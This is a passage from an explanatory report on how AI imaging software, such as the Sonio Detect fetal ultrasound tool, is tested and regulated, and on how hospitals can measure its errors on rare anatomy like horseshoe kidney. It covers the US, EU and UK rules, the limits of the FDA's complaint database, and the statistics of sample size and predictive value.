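This safeguard is harder to apply to ultrasound, because the person holding the probe chooses which images to save. If that person accepts a wrong AI label and moves on, the second reader may have no image of the variant. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, notes that no experiment has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

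## A fetal ultrasound complaint and the rules for medical image software

Sonographers already use software that labels anatomy while they scan. Someone complained to the FDA that one such program, Sonio Detect, was associating fetal structures with the wrong body parts. The complaint is a single unverified report with no alleged injury. But with Sonio Detect's public records, we can follow the program from its first tests to the complaint and see how much a regulator learns about its errors along the way.

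### A checklist with two kidneys on it

During a routine fetal scan, a sonographer saves a set of standard views, such as a slice through the four chambers of the heart. The Sonio Detect software receives each image during the scan, identifies the view, looks for the structures that belong in it and compares the image with a list of criteria. If it can't confirm a criterion, it highlights that item in yellow, and the sonographer can take another image or overrule the software. Sonio Detect is a specialized system that helps sonographers save a complete set of images, and its stated purpose does not include finding anomalies.

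The FDA (2024) published the criteria when it cleared version 2 of the software. Each criterion requires a structure to be present or absent. For example, the view of the kidneys must show two kidneys and no stomach.

The criteria for a good image therefore include typical anatomy. If a fetus has only one kidney, the software should leave the item yellow, but the sonographer may blame a poor view and try again before suspecting an anomaly. If the software wrongly confirms two kidneys, the sonographer has no prompt to look again. Images of a fetus with situs inversus could pass every check, because none of the criteria covers which side an organ is on.

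### How Sonio tested the software

Sonio, the French company that makes the software, has obtained clearance for three versions. Each time, it had to show that the new product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the US market. Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* reproduces the company's summary for the first version, and the FDA (2026) published the summary for the third.

| Version | Date of clearance | Compared with | Test images |
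|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 July 2023 | SonoLyst, a similar program from GE | 17,885 |
| 2 | 26 April 2024 | Version 1 | 36,769 |
| 3 | 16 March 2026 | Version 2 | 22,496 |

In Sonio's tests, version 2 recognised 93.7% of the images of 18 standard views from the second and third trimesters. For 21 structures in the chest and abdomen, it found 91.9% of those present in the images (its sensitivity), and its specificity was 97.6%. Sonio gives no separate figure for the kidneys. The company also checked the results by ultrasound machine, stage of pregnancy, and the mother's age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. It did no clinical study, because the comparison with version 1 did not require one.

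Sonio does not state whether any of the fetuses had abnormal anatomy, but we can estimate how many would have had it by chance. For another product, described below, Sonio's test set had about eight images per examination. At that ratio, the 36,769 images would come from about 4,700 examinations. If these were ordinary pregnancies and the usual rates applied, about nine fetuses would have a horseshoe kidney and probably none would have situs inversus. A program could fail on all of them without visibly affecting the results.

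For version 3, Sonio added "confounding cases" to the groups it checked but did not define the term, which could include anomalies or images that are hard to read for other reasons. Version 3 recognised 90.1% of the images from the second and third trimesters, a smaller share than version 2, but it had to distinguish 40 views instead of 18 and was tested on different images. Sonio's table of structures lists kidneys without marking them as detectable at any stage of pregnancy, so it is unclear whether version 3 still checks for two kidneys.

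### The same company's test on situs inversus

Sonio did test another program, Sonio Suspect, on rare anatomy. The program, which the FDA cleared in 2025, looks for eight abnormal findings, including reversed organs in the chest and in the abdomen. The company tested it on 8,745 images from 1,115 examinations. Sensitivity and specificity were both 99.3% for reversed abdominal organs. For reversed chest organs, sensitivity was 96.1% and specificity was 95.8%.

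Thirteen doctors then read 750 images with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. A third of the images showed an abnormal finding. The doctors' average score rose from 0.689 without the software to 0.909 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a doctor rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. For reversed organs in the chest, the doctors did little better than guessing without the software, at 0.616, and scored 0.906 with it.

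These results show that a company can collect scans of rare anatomy when it wants to claim its software detects such anatomy. But none of the eight findings concerns the kidneys, ureters, spine or fingers, so a clear result from Sonio Suspect gives no information about abnormalities there. False alarms also remain a problem. If 1 in 10,000 fetuses had reversed abdominal organs, a specificity of 99.3% would mean about 70 false alarms for every true one.

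For some findings, Sonio Suspect requires the user to enter the position of the fetus. If the user enters "other or unknown", the software reports that it can't analyse the image. This is safer than assuming the usual arrangement, because left and right in the image depend on how the fetus is lying, and the same feature would be useful in other tools.

### The complaint

Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) quotes the complaint about Sonio Detect. The complainant wrote that the algorithm was faulty and "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The complaint does not claim that any patient was harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the complaint "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything about it.

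Reuters dates the complaint to June 2025 in its article but to June 2022 in a highlighted quotation beside it. The later date is much more likely because the FDA did not clear the first version of Sonio Detect until July 2023, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. In June 2025, the latest cleared version was version 2.

The quoted wording omits most of what a hospital would want to know, including which structures the software mislabelled, how many images were involved, and whether the fetus had unusual anatomy. In testing, version 2 failed to recognise about 1 in 16 images of the standard views from later pregnancy, so some wrong labels are to be expected even if it performs equally well in use. The complaint could describe such errors, a fault that appeared after an update, or a mistake by the person using the software. Sonio stated in its February 2026 summary for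 version 3 that version 2 had not been recalled for a design fault.

The complaint is therefore weak evidence that Sonio Detect sometimes mislabels anatomy in practice, and no evidence about how it handles anatomical variants.

### 1,401 reports and no error rate

The FDA keeps a public database, known as MAUDE, of reports about device problems. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

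The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these numbers to calculate a rate. People do not report every problem, the reports they file may be unverified, and the database does not record how often hospitals use each device. Reuters adds that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. A single report can also summarise many events.

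Roughly, the number of reports about an error is

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

and only the number on the left is public. Suppose that tool A reads a million scans and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and that users notice and report 1% of the errors. That makes 10 reports. Tool B reads 100,000 scans and gets 10% wrong, but its errors are harder to see, and users notice and report only 0.1%. That also makes 10 reports, although tool B is wrong 100 times as often.

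A report does not establish a cause either. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, and that problems with displaying the data caused some of the others. The company has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every case fully, so the 16 reports could represent anywhere from one wrong reading to 16.

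The injuries that Reuters describes in most detail involve the TruDi Navigation System, which tracks a surgeon's instruments during sinus operations. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. Its AI does label parts of the patient's anatomy to plan a route, but giving the wrong instrument position is a different error from misreading a scan, so these claims should not be counted as cases of AI misreading rare anatomy. Integra LifeSciences, which owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence linking the system to the injuries.

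Recalls are firmer evidence than complaints, because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. In a research letter cited by Reuters, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some problems emerge only once hospitals start using a product. But a company can recall a device for reasons unrelated to reading images, so these figures do not show how often AI devices misread anatomy.

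### Why a missed variant may never be reported

People can only report errors they notice. A trained sonographer may notice a wrong label on a fetal heart because it is on the screen in front of them. But a draft report that wrongly describes two normal kidneys looks like thousands of correct drafts, so the radiologist who signs it has no reason to report an error.

US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but they don't have to report a malfunction that does no harm, even when someone notices it. In the earlier harm-chain example, 1,000 wrong drafts about horseshoe kidneys led to one injury. Even if the hospital reported that injury, the other 999 errors would not appear in the database unless the hospital chose to report them too.

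The one injury might not be reported as a software problem either. The surgeon who finds an unexpected bridge of tissue sees a report signed by a radiologist, possibly years earlier. To trace the injury to the software, someone would have to know that it wrote the first draft and find that draft. This is impossible if the hospital doesn't keep drafts, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

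The absence of reports about horseshoe kidneys is therefore not reassuring. To know its own error rate, a hospital has to actively look for errors.

### United States: the claim decides the test

Regulators could close some of this gap by requiring results on rare anatomy before a product goes on sale. None of the main rules in the US, the EU or the UK explicitly requires these results, but all of them allow a regulator to request them.

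US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software only if it meets four conditions. The first is that it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. A program that drafts a report from a CT scan is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every word, whereas one that suggests guidelines based on the radiologist's typed findings may not be.

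Most image-reading software reaches the US market the way Sonio's did, through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer compares its product with an earlier one. The two don't have to be very similar. Sonio compared Sonio Suspect with Koios DS, which assesses breast lesions and thyroid nodules in adults. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" for AI and relies on manufacturers to do a good job. Sonio collected new test images for every version, but the comparison with an earlier device doesn't settle which patients the test has to include.

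That depends largely on what the company claims. Sonio Suspect belongs to a class of diagnostic software regulated under *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The company must show that the software improves readers' performance. Its tests must include enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with other diseases or with features that could confuse the software. The labelling must warn of situations in which the device may fail, including "for certain subpopulations". An FDA order of January 2020, available on the government site govinfo, uses similar wording about cohorts for triage software.

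The regulation does not mention anatomical variants, and a company could satisfy it with results by age, sex and type of scanner. A reviewer could still reasonably decide that people with horseshoe kidneys are an important cohort for a tool that plans kidney surgery. The FDA classified Sonio Detect, which checks for two kidneys, under a regulation for ultrasound systems instead, so the wording about cohorts does not apply to it directly. Sonio Detect therefore had to meet less specific requirements than the program that looks for reversed organs, even though its mistakes could hide an anomaly.

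The published summaries omit some test results. For example, Sonio reports its detailed subgroup results for Sonio Suspect in the user manual. A hospital that finds nothing about variants in a public summary should ask for the manual and the full test report before concluding that no results exist.

FDA review of this software may become less strict. In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to partially exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review in exchange for additional controls. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes in its comments that the petition covers Sonio Suspect's class of software. The ACR also argues that accrediting hospitals for how they manage AI could add safeguards beyond those that apply to manufacturers.

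The FDA also has fewer specialists to review company submissions. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in 2025, and two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the health department said the agency still applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

A significant change to a cleared model normally needs a new clearance, but a company can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what results the new model must achieve. The company can then make those changes without a new clearance each time. This could help patients with rare anatomy, since a developer could add scans of variants to the training data and release the better model quickly. It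 could also harm them if the plan requires only that average accuracy stays the same, because an update that slightly improves results on typical cases could pass even if it makes horseshoe kidneys harder to detect. A hospital can ask whether a product has such a plan and whether the tests in it include variants.

### European Union: evidence for the intended patients

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence suited to the product's purpose and intended patients, and keep collecting it once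 the product is on sale.

A notified body could ask for results on people with anatomical variants, who are among the intended patients of almost any imaging tool, but the regulation does not require it to. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and a statistically significant rise in less serious ones if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. Reporting such a rise could in principle reveal repeated wrong labels, but only if users tell the manufacturer about them.

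The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. Training and testing data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

However, representative data is a poor safeguard for rare anatomy, because a representative sample of 1,000 patients would contain only about two with a horseshoe kidney. The requirement to report on specific groups is more promising, but a manufacturer may argue that "where appropriate" excludes a group this small.

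These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly. A hospital that buys a tool in late 2026 should therefore rely on the Medical Device Regulation and its own contract with the supplier.

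Under the AI Act, a change to the software does not count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment if the manufacturer described it in advance and the original assessment covered it. As in the US, the benefit for patients with rare anatomy depends on which cases the manufacturer has to test again.

### United Kingdom: older rules under revision

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU rules. These regulations treat software intended for diagnosis as a medical device too, but they place some software in the lowest risk class, where a manufacturer can declare that its product meets the requirements without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU rules, so an EU notified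 body may have reviewed the evidence for a tool used in a British hospital.

Since June 2025, the MHRA has required manufacturers to monitor devices already in use more thoroughly and to report serious incidents within 15 days, half the previous limit. This should bring reports in sooner, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

The MHRA comes closest to addressing subgroups in ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, which it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Under these principles, test data should represent the intended patients, and users should be told how the model performs for "appropriate subgroups". The principles are not binding and do not mention rare anatomy. The three agencies also published principles for planned model updates in 2023.

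In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. A requirement to report results for named anatomical variants would fit easily into such rules, at least for tools that help plan operations.

### General chatbots

Under all three systems, whether a product is regulated depends first on the purpose its maker gives it, which largely excludes general chatbots. A company needs clearance or approval to sell a model for reading CT scans, but generally doesn't need it to offer a general chatbot without medical claims, even if the chatbot will describe a CT scan that a doctor uploads. The MHRA took this position in a 2023 blog post on large language models, adding that a model developed, adapted or directed towards medical purposes is likely to count as a medical device.

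The line is not always clear. Regulators can look beyond a product's official description to advertising and other statements, so a disclaimer may not protect a company that also promotes its chatbot for reading scans.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. None of these requires a developer to measure how well its model reads scans. A hospital that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of a provider once those duties apply. This could happen to a hospital that builds a report-drafting tool on a general chatbot, but probably not to a doctor who uploads one scan out of curiosity.

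As a result, the models with the best-documented errors on rare anatomy are the least supervised. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on AdversarialAnatomyBench, but their developers have no duty under device law to test them on horseshoe kidneys or to report a misread scan. A doctor could still complain voluntarily to the regulator or the developer. Otherwise, the hospital decides whether staff may use a chatbot to read a scan and whether to keep a record of the answer.

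## Testing a tool on rare anatomy before use

A hospital that wants results on horseshoe kidneys has to ask the developer or run its own test. Suppose the hospital is considering a tool that drafts reports on abdominal CT scans for radiologists to edit and sign. It wants to know how often the draft would describe two separate kidneys in a patient whose kidneys are joined, and how often it would report a horseshoe kidney in a patient without one.

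### How overall accuracy hides the problem

Imagine that the tool describes the kidneys correctly in 95% of patients with ordinary kidneys and in none of the patients with a horseshoe kidney. If 1 patient in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, its overall accuracy is

(0.998 × 95%) + (0.002 × 0%) = 94.8%

One tool might be right 95% of the time for all patients, while another is equally accurate for most patients but misreads every horseshoe kidney. In a test on 10,000 scans, about 20 patients would have a horseshoe kidney, so the first tool would produce only about 19 more correct reports than the second. Chance alone typically moves the number of correct reports by about 22 in either direction, so a hospital could not use overall accuracy to tell the tools apart.

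The worse tool can even have the higher overall accuracy. A tool that gets 96% of ordinary kidneys right and misses every horseshoe kidney scores 95.8% overall, while one that is right 95% of the time in both groups scores 95%. The hospital therefore needs a separate result for horseshoe kidneys, based on enough cases to be reliable.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool's true miss rate for horseshoe kidneys is *m*. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* patients is

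(1 − m)ⁿ

If the tool does make no mistakes, the hospital can ask how high *m* could be before such a clean result became implausible. Researchers usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 patients, *m* is 4.95%. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, the tool would get through 59 patients without a miss less than 5% of the time. *m* is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 5.1% for 59 patients.

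This is a one-sided bound, which suits a hospital that only wants to rule out a high miss rate. The upper limit of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would be 6.1%, and lowering it to 5% would take 72 patients.

Horseshoe kidney appears in about 1 in 500 scans, so a hospital would need about 29,500 consecutive scans to find 59 cases. At 20,000 abdominal scans a year, that would take about 18 months. Situs inversus appears in about 1 in 10,000, so finding 59 cases would take about 590,000 scans, or nearly 30 years.

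These are averages, so 29,500 scans could easily contain only 50 horseshoe kidneys. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 59, the hospital would need about 36,000 scans. The prevalence is also uncertain. *Horseshoe kidney with triple renal arteries and an aberrant right testicular artery* (Borthakur, Sehgal and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1 in 600 to 1 in 400, which would put the average number of scans needed between 23,600 and 35,400.

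A single miss raises the number of cases needed:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for an upper bound of 5% | Consecutive scans at 1 in 500 | Consecutive scans at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29,500 | 590,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 46,500 | 930,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 76,500 | 1,530,000 |

The hospital should choose a row before it starts. If it tests 59 patients but is willing to add 34 more to try for the second row if it finds one miss, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% has a 7.5% overall chance of passing instead of 5%.

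The smallest test can also fail a good tool. A tool that misses only 1% of horseshoe kidneys has a 45% chance of failing a test of 59 patients, because a single miss is enough to fail. With 153 patients and up to three misses allowed, the same tool would pass 93% of the time. A hospital that can find enough cases should use the larger test.

Showing that a tool is bad takes far fewer cases. If it misses half of horseshoe kidneys, it has about a 3% chance of getting five in a row right. The models tested on AdversarialAnatomyBench did much worse than that on fused kidneys, so it makes sense to start with about ten cases and collect the rest only if the tool does well on them.

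### Choosing variants and finding cases

Waiting for rare cases to arrive is impractical, so the hospital has to search its archive for them and build an enriched sample. It first has to decide which variants to include, and a good starting point is the severity of the possible injury and the operations it performs. A hospital that repairs aneurysms and removes kidneys has good reason to put horseshoe kidney first. It could add smaller groups of patients with a pelvic kidney or a second vena cava.

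Fifty-nine cases is a realistic target, since single hospitals have collected more. *Evaluation of Renal Artery Variations in Horseshoe Kidneys with Computed Tomography* used contrast CT scans of 145 people with a horseshoe kidney from one hospital in Ankara. *The level of origin of renal arteries in horseshoe kidney* used 83 cases from 11 years of CT scans of the aorta at a hospital in Łódź.

Testers can find cases by searching old reports for words such as "horseshoe" and "fused", but someone then has to check the scans. Aihara, de Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, searched Brazilian radiology reports for an unusual artery and selected 1,200 examinations. Radiologists reviewed the images and found that about 241 of these were normal. If the researchers had trusted the reports, a perfect detector would have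 appeared to miss about a fifth of the cases.

Surgical records are also useful, because a surgeon may have seen a bridge of tissue between the kidneys that the radiologist did not report. A clinic for people with Turner syndrome is another good source of cases, because horseshoe kidney is common among them.

Every source of test cases has some selection bias, so the patients in the test differ systematically from those the tool will be used on. In the Ankara series, 80% of the patients were men, although men usually make up about two-thirds. The Łódź patients were 66 on average, probably because doctors mostly scan the aorta in older people. A hospital should compare its test cases with its ordinary patients on age, sex and the reason for the scan.

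A report search also has a subtler bias, because it finds only the horseshoe kidneys that a radiologist noticed. These are probably the easier ones to spot, so a tool that does well on them could still miss the others. The hospital can roughly estimate how many the search missed from the number of patients it scanned. If it scanned 100,000 different patients, its archive should contain about 200 horseshoe kidneys. If the search finds only 120, either it missed many or the variant is less common among the hospital's patients.

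Software that outlines organs could find some of the missing cases without using the reports. *Kidney segmentation in neck-to-knee body MRI of 40,000 UK Biobank participants* (2020) describes a program that outlines kidney tissue and counts the separate pieces. Fewer than two pieces can mean that the kidneys are fused, that a surgeon removed one, or that the program failed.

Disagreement between two programs is another clue that a scan may show rare anatomy. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) ran two outlining programs on 1,000 MRI scans and inspected the 40 on which they disagreed most. Horseshoe kidneys caused some of both programs' errors. If a similar check on CT also picked out 4% of scans, a radiologist would have to review 1,180 of 29,500, which is feasible. Nobody appears to have measured how many horseshoe kidneys either method would find, and both studies used MRI.

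### Ordinary scans and the reference standard

The hospital needs two sets of scans of ordinary anatomy, for different purposes. The first pairs each horseshoe kidney scan with the same kind of scan from a patient of the same sex and a similar age, taken on a similar machine in the same period. If the tool does worse on the horseshoe kidneys, image quality is an unlikely explanation. AdversarialAnatomyBench uses the same paired design, but with looser matching.

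The Łódź study shows what can go wrong without matching. Its horseshoe kidneys came from scans between 2006 and 2017, but its 248 ordinary cases all came from the last 11 months of that period. That difference hardly matters in a study of where arteries begin. In a test of software, though, a tool could do badly on the horseshoe kidneys just because many of those scans are older.

The second set is for counting false alarms and should be much larger, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than there are true cases. If the tool raised no false alarms in 59 ordinary scans, the hospital could conclude only that the rate is probably below 5%, or 4,990 false alarms per 100,000 patients. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need 2,995 ordinary scans without a false alarm. The scans should be consecutive so that they represent the patients the tool will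 be used on. The workload is manageable because a radiologist only has to check the scans on which the tool reports a horseshoe kidney.

The reference standard is better set by two radiologists who read each whole scan independently, without seeing the draft or the original report, than taken from the original report itself. A third radiologist settles any disagreement. If the original report were the standard and it had omitted a horseshoe kidney, a tool that found the kidney would be marked as raising a false alarm, and a tool that also missed it would be marked correct.

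If a surgeon has seen the kidneys, the operation note can confirm the reading. This is especially useful when the bridge is only fibrous tissue, which may be harder to recognise on a scan than working kidney tissue. But the hospital should not restrict the test to patients with an operation note, because most people with a horseshoe kidney never have surgery.

The Ankara and Łódź studies both left out scans that were too poor to show the arteries clearly. That was sensible for their purpose, but a drafting tool will receive blurred scans and scans with metal artefacts, so the hospital should include them in the test. Scans on which the radiologists cannot tell whether the kidneys are joined belong in a separate group, for which a correct draft would describe this as uncertain.

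### Routine cases and whole scans

Teaching collections can look like a shortcut for testing because they already contain many rare cases with confirmed answers. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced RadM-Bench, which compares 360 public teaching cases from Eurorad, a European collection, with 360 unpublished routine cases from a hospital in China. Ten models each proposed five diagnoses per case, and two radiologists graded the answers from 0 to 3, giving less credit when the correct diagnosis was further down the list.

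OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones when given the patient's history and images that a radiologist had selected. The other three commercial models also did worse on the routine cases. One possible reason is that the commercial models had seen the teaching cases in training. But InternVL3-78B, an open model, scored 0.75 on the routine cases and only 0.48 on the teaching cases, so a hospital cannot estimate a model's score on routine cases by subtracting a fixed amount from its score on teaching cases.

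The two sets also differ in language and difficulty. To test the effect of language, the researchers translated the Chinese histories into English, and all ten models scored lower on the translations. The Chinese text therefore probably did not cause the commercial models' lower scores, although the translation may have lost some information.

The results for rare diseases also reversed between the teaching cases and the routine ones. Given only the history, nine of the ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but seven did worse on rare diseases in the routine cases. Perhaps people who write up a rare disease for teaching include the details that point to it. However, the routine set had only 31 cases of rare disease, and five models again did better on these once they could see the selected images.

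RadM-Bench also tested models on whole scans converted to video. Two of the models could not process the whole scans, and the other eight scored 5% to 31% lower on them than on the selected images. A radiologist who selects the slice showing the bridge of a horseshoe kidney has already found the abnormality for the tool, so a test on selected slices could make a drafting tool look better than it is.

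RadM-Bench covers diseases rather than anatomical variants, and newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its scores are a poor guide to products now on sale. They still give a hospital good reason to test a tool on its own routine cases, using complete scans sent from the archive in the same format as in daily use. If the tool will normally receive the request form and earlier reports, the hospital should run each scan with and without them.

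The hospital also needs a rule for scoring draft reports. "Horseshoe kidney" and "the kidneys join at their lower ends" clearly count as correct. "Both kidneys are normal" is a miss. A draft that mentions only a stone in the left kidney is harder to classify, but it should also count as a miss because a surgeon reading it would not learn of the bridge between the kidneys. The hospital could record such omissions separately from false statements. Whoever scores the drafts should not know what the reference standard found.

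These tests measure errors in drafts, but patients depend on the signed report. To measure errors in signed reports, the hospital could have some radiologists edit drafts for a mix of horseshoe kidneys and ordinary cases, and have others report the same scans without a draft. The radiologists should know they are in a study but not which variant it concerns, because people who expect horseshoe kidneys will look for them.

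### From an enriched sample to 100,000 patients

Totals from an enriched sample do not apply to ordinary practice, but the error rates within each group can if the cases are representative. Reweighting combines those rates with the real prevalence:

misses per 100,000 scans = 100,000 × prevalence × miss rate

false alarms per 100,000 scans = 100,000 × (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 120 scans of horseshoe kidneys and 3,000 ordinary scans. At a prevalence of 1 in 500, the results convert as follows.

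| Result | In the test | Rate | Per 100,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe kidney found | 90 of 120 | 75% | 150 |
| Horseshoe kidney missed | 30 of 120 | 25% | 50 |
| False alarm | 6 of 3,000 | 0.2% | 200 |

In the test, 90 of the 96 alarms were correct, or 94%. In ordinary practice only 150 of 350 would be, or 43%.

The estimate of 50 misses is uncertain for two reasons. With 30 misses in 120 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 18% to 33%, or 36 to 67 misses per 100,000 scans. The prevalence also depends on where the hospital uses the tool. A prevalence of 1 in 666 would mean 38 misses, and a prevalence of 1 in 304, as in a urology clinic, would mean 82.

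Reweighting can also correct for a sample with too many cases of one kind. Suppose 60 of the 120 horseshoe kidneys came from surgical records, and the tool missed 6 of them (10%). Scans for planning an operation are often detailed, so it might well find these easier. It missed 24 of the other 60 (40%). The Ankara study cites an estimate that 25% of horseshoe kidneys need an operation. If the same share applied to the hospital's patients, the miss rate would be

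(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 40%) = 32.5%

or 65 misses per 100,000 scans instead of 50. This correction works only for groups that appear in the sample. If the search found none of the horseshoe kidneys that radiologists overlooked, no weight can make up for their absence.

### False alarms from a knee artery detector

The detector that Aihara and colleagues built is a real example of how positive predictive value falls between a test and ordinary practice. The anterior tibial artery supplies the front of the lower leg. In some people it branches off higher than usual, above a small muscle at the back of the knee, and then runs between that muscle and the shinbone. A surgeon who cuts or drills through the top of the shinbone can injure it. Published estimates of the variant's prevalence range from 0.4% to 6%.

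The purpose-built detector gives each MRI slice a probability of showing the unusual artery. It flags the examination if the average probability across all slices exceeds 0.17. The researchers chose this threshold on a validation set in which 39% of patients had the variant. They then applied the threshold to a test set from the same network of clinics, where a similar proportion had the variant, and to examinations from a public hospital in São Paulo, where 6% had it.

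| | Same network | Public hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the variant | 36.5% | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.1% | 66.0% |

At the public hospital, the detector found the artery in 35 patients and missed it in one. It raised 18 false alarms and correctly cleared 536 patients. The positive predictive value is therefore 35 out of 53, or 66%.

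Lower prevalence explains only part of the fall from 98%. With the sensitivity and specificity from the first test, the positive predictive value at the public hospital would have been about 85%. The rest of the fall comes from specificity, which dropped from 98.9% to 96.9%, nearly tripling the rate of false alarms. Aihara and colleagues suggest that the public hospital's patients had more complex conditions and that its scanners were older.

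Even 6% is at the top of the published range, and the researchers found possible cases there by searching reports for the word "aberrant", so the sample may still contain more variants than ordinary practice. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value at 1% prevalence would be

(0.972 × 0.01) / (0.972 × 0.01 + 0.0325 × 0.99) = 23%

Among 100,000 patients, the detector would find about 970 of the 1,000 with the variant and raise about 3,200 false alarms. If only 0.4% of patients had the variant, the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 11%. As with horseshoe kidneys, this many false alarms would be easier to justify when checking scans before an operation than when checking every scan.

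The detector missed one of 36 patients with the variant, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 12.5%, so it could still miss as many as one in eight. The four counts add up to only 590 examinations, although the paper describes a set of 617 that included 37 patients with the variant. If the detector also missed the 37th patient, its sensitivity would be 94.6%.

Some of the false alarms came from other unusual anatomy. In one case, the artery divided higher than usual but in a way that did not matter to a surgeon. A test for horseshoe kidneys should likewise include conditions that resemble them, such as two separate kidneys that lie unusually close together. If the scans without horseshoe kidneys are all easy to classify, the hospital will underestimate how often the tool raises false alarms.

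### Pooled variants and synthetic images

A hospital should report the miss rate for each variant separately, even if some variants have only a few patients, because pooling them can hide large differences. Suppose a test includes 80 duplicated ureters and 20 horseshoe kidneys, and the tool misses 4 of the ureters and 16 of the kidneys. The pooled miss rate is 20%, but the rate is 5% for the ureters and 80% for the kidneys. The report should also state how uncertain the rates from small samples are. For example, six cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

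A program's accuracy can vary widely even within one part of the body. In the review by Mahgoub and colleagues, one program looked for three variants around the nasal sinuses, and the average of its sensitivity and specificity ranged from 64% to 78% across the variants. Another labelled liver vessels with an accuracy of 81% to 99%, depending on the vessel.

Pooling cases across hospitals is a better solution. If each hospital sees two patients with situs inversus a year, 30 hospitals could collect about 60 cases in a year. The cases would also come from different scanners and patient populations, but the hospitals would first have to agree on the reference standard.

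Developers can also create synthetic cases, for example by editing a bridge of tissue into an ordinary scan. They can then change the thickness of the bridge to see when the tool stops detecting it. But the edited scan may lack other features of a horseshoe kidney, such as its low position and extra arteries, and may contain artificial edges that the tool can recognise. A failure on a realistic synthetic case is a reason for concern, but a success should not count towards the 59.

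Slices, cropped images and altered copies from one patient should not count as separate cases because, as Mahgoub and colleagues point out, they are not independent observations. Ten scans of one person with a horseshoe kidney therefore count as one case. In one study they review, the researchers started with 856 scans, but the test set consisted of 34 cropped images.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

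Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the tool before testing, which inflates the results. In its simplest form, the same patient appears in both the training and test data. Mahgoub and colleagues could not tell whether one dental study had avoided this. The study used 2,040 teeth from 1,020 people, and if one tooth was in the training data and its counterpart from the other side of the mouth was in the test data, the program was tested on a jaw it had been trained on. Aihara and colleagues prevented this overlap by dividing their data by patient.

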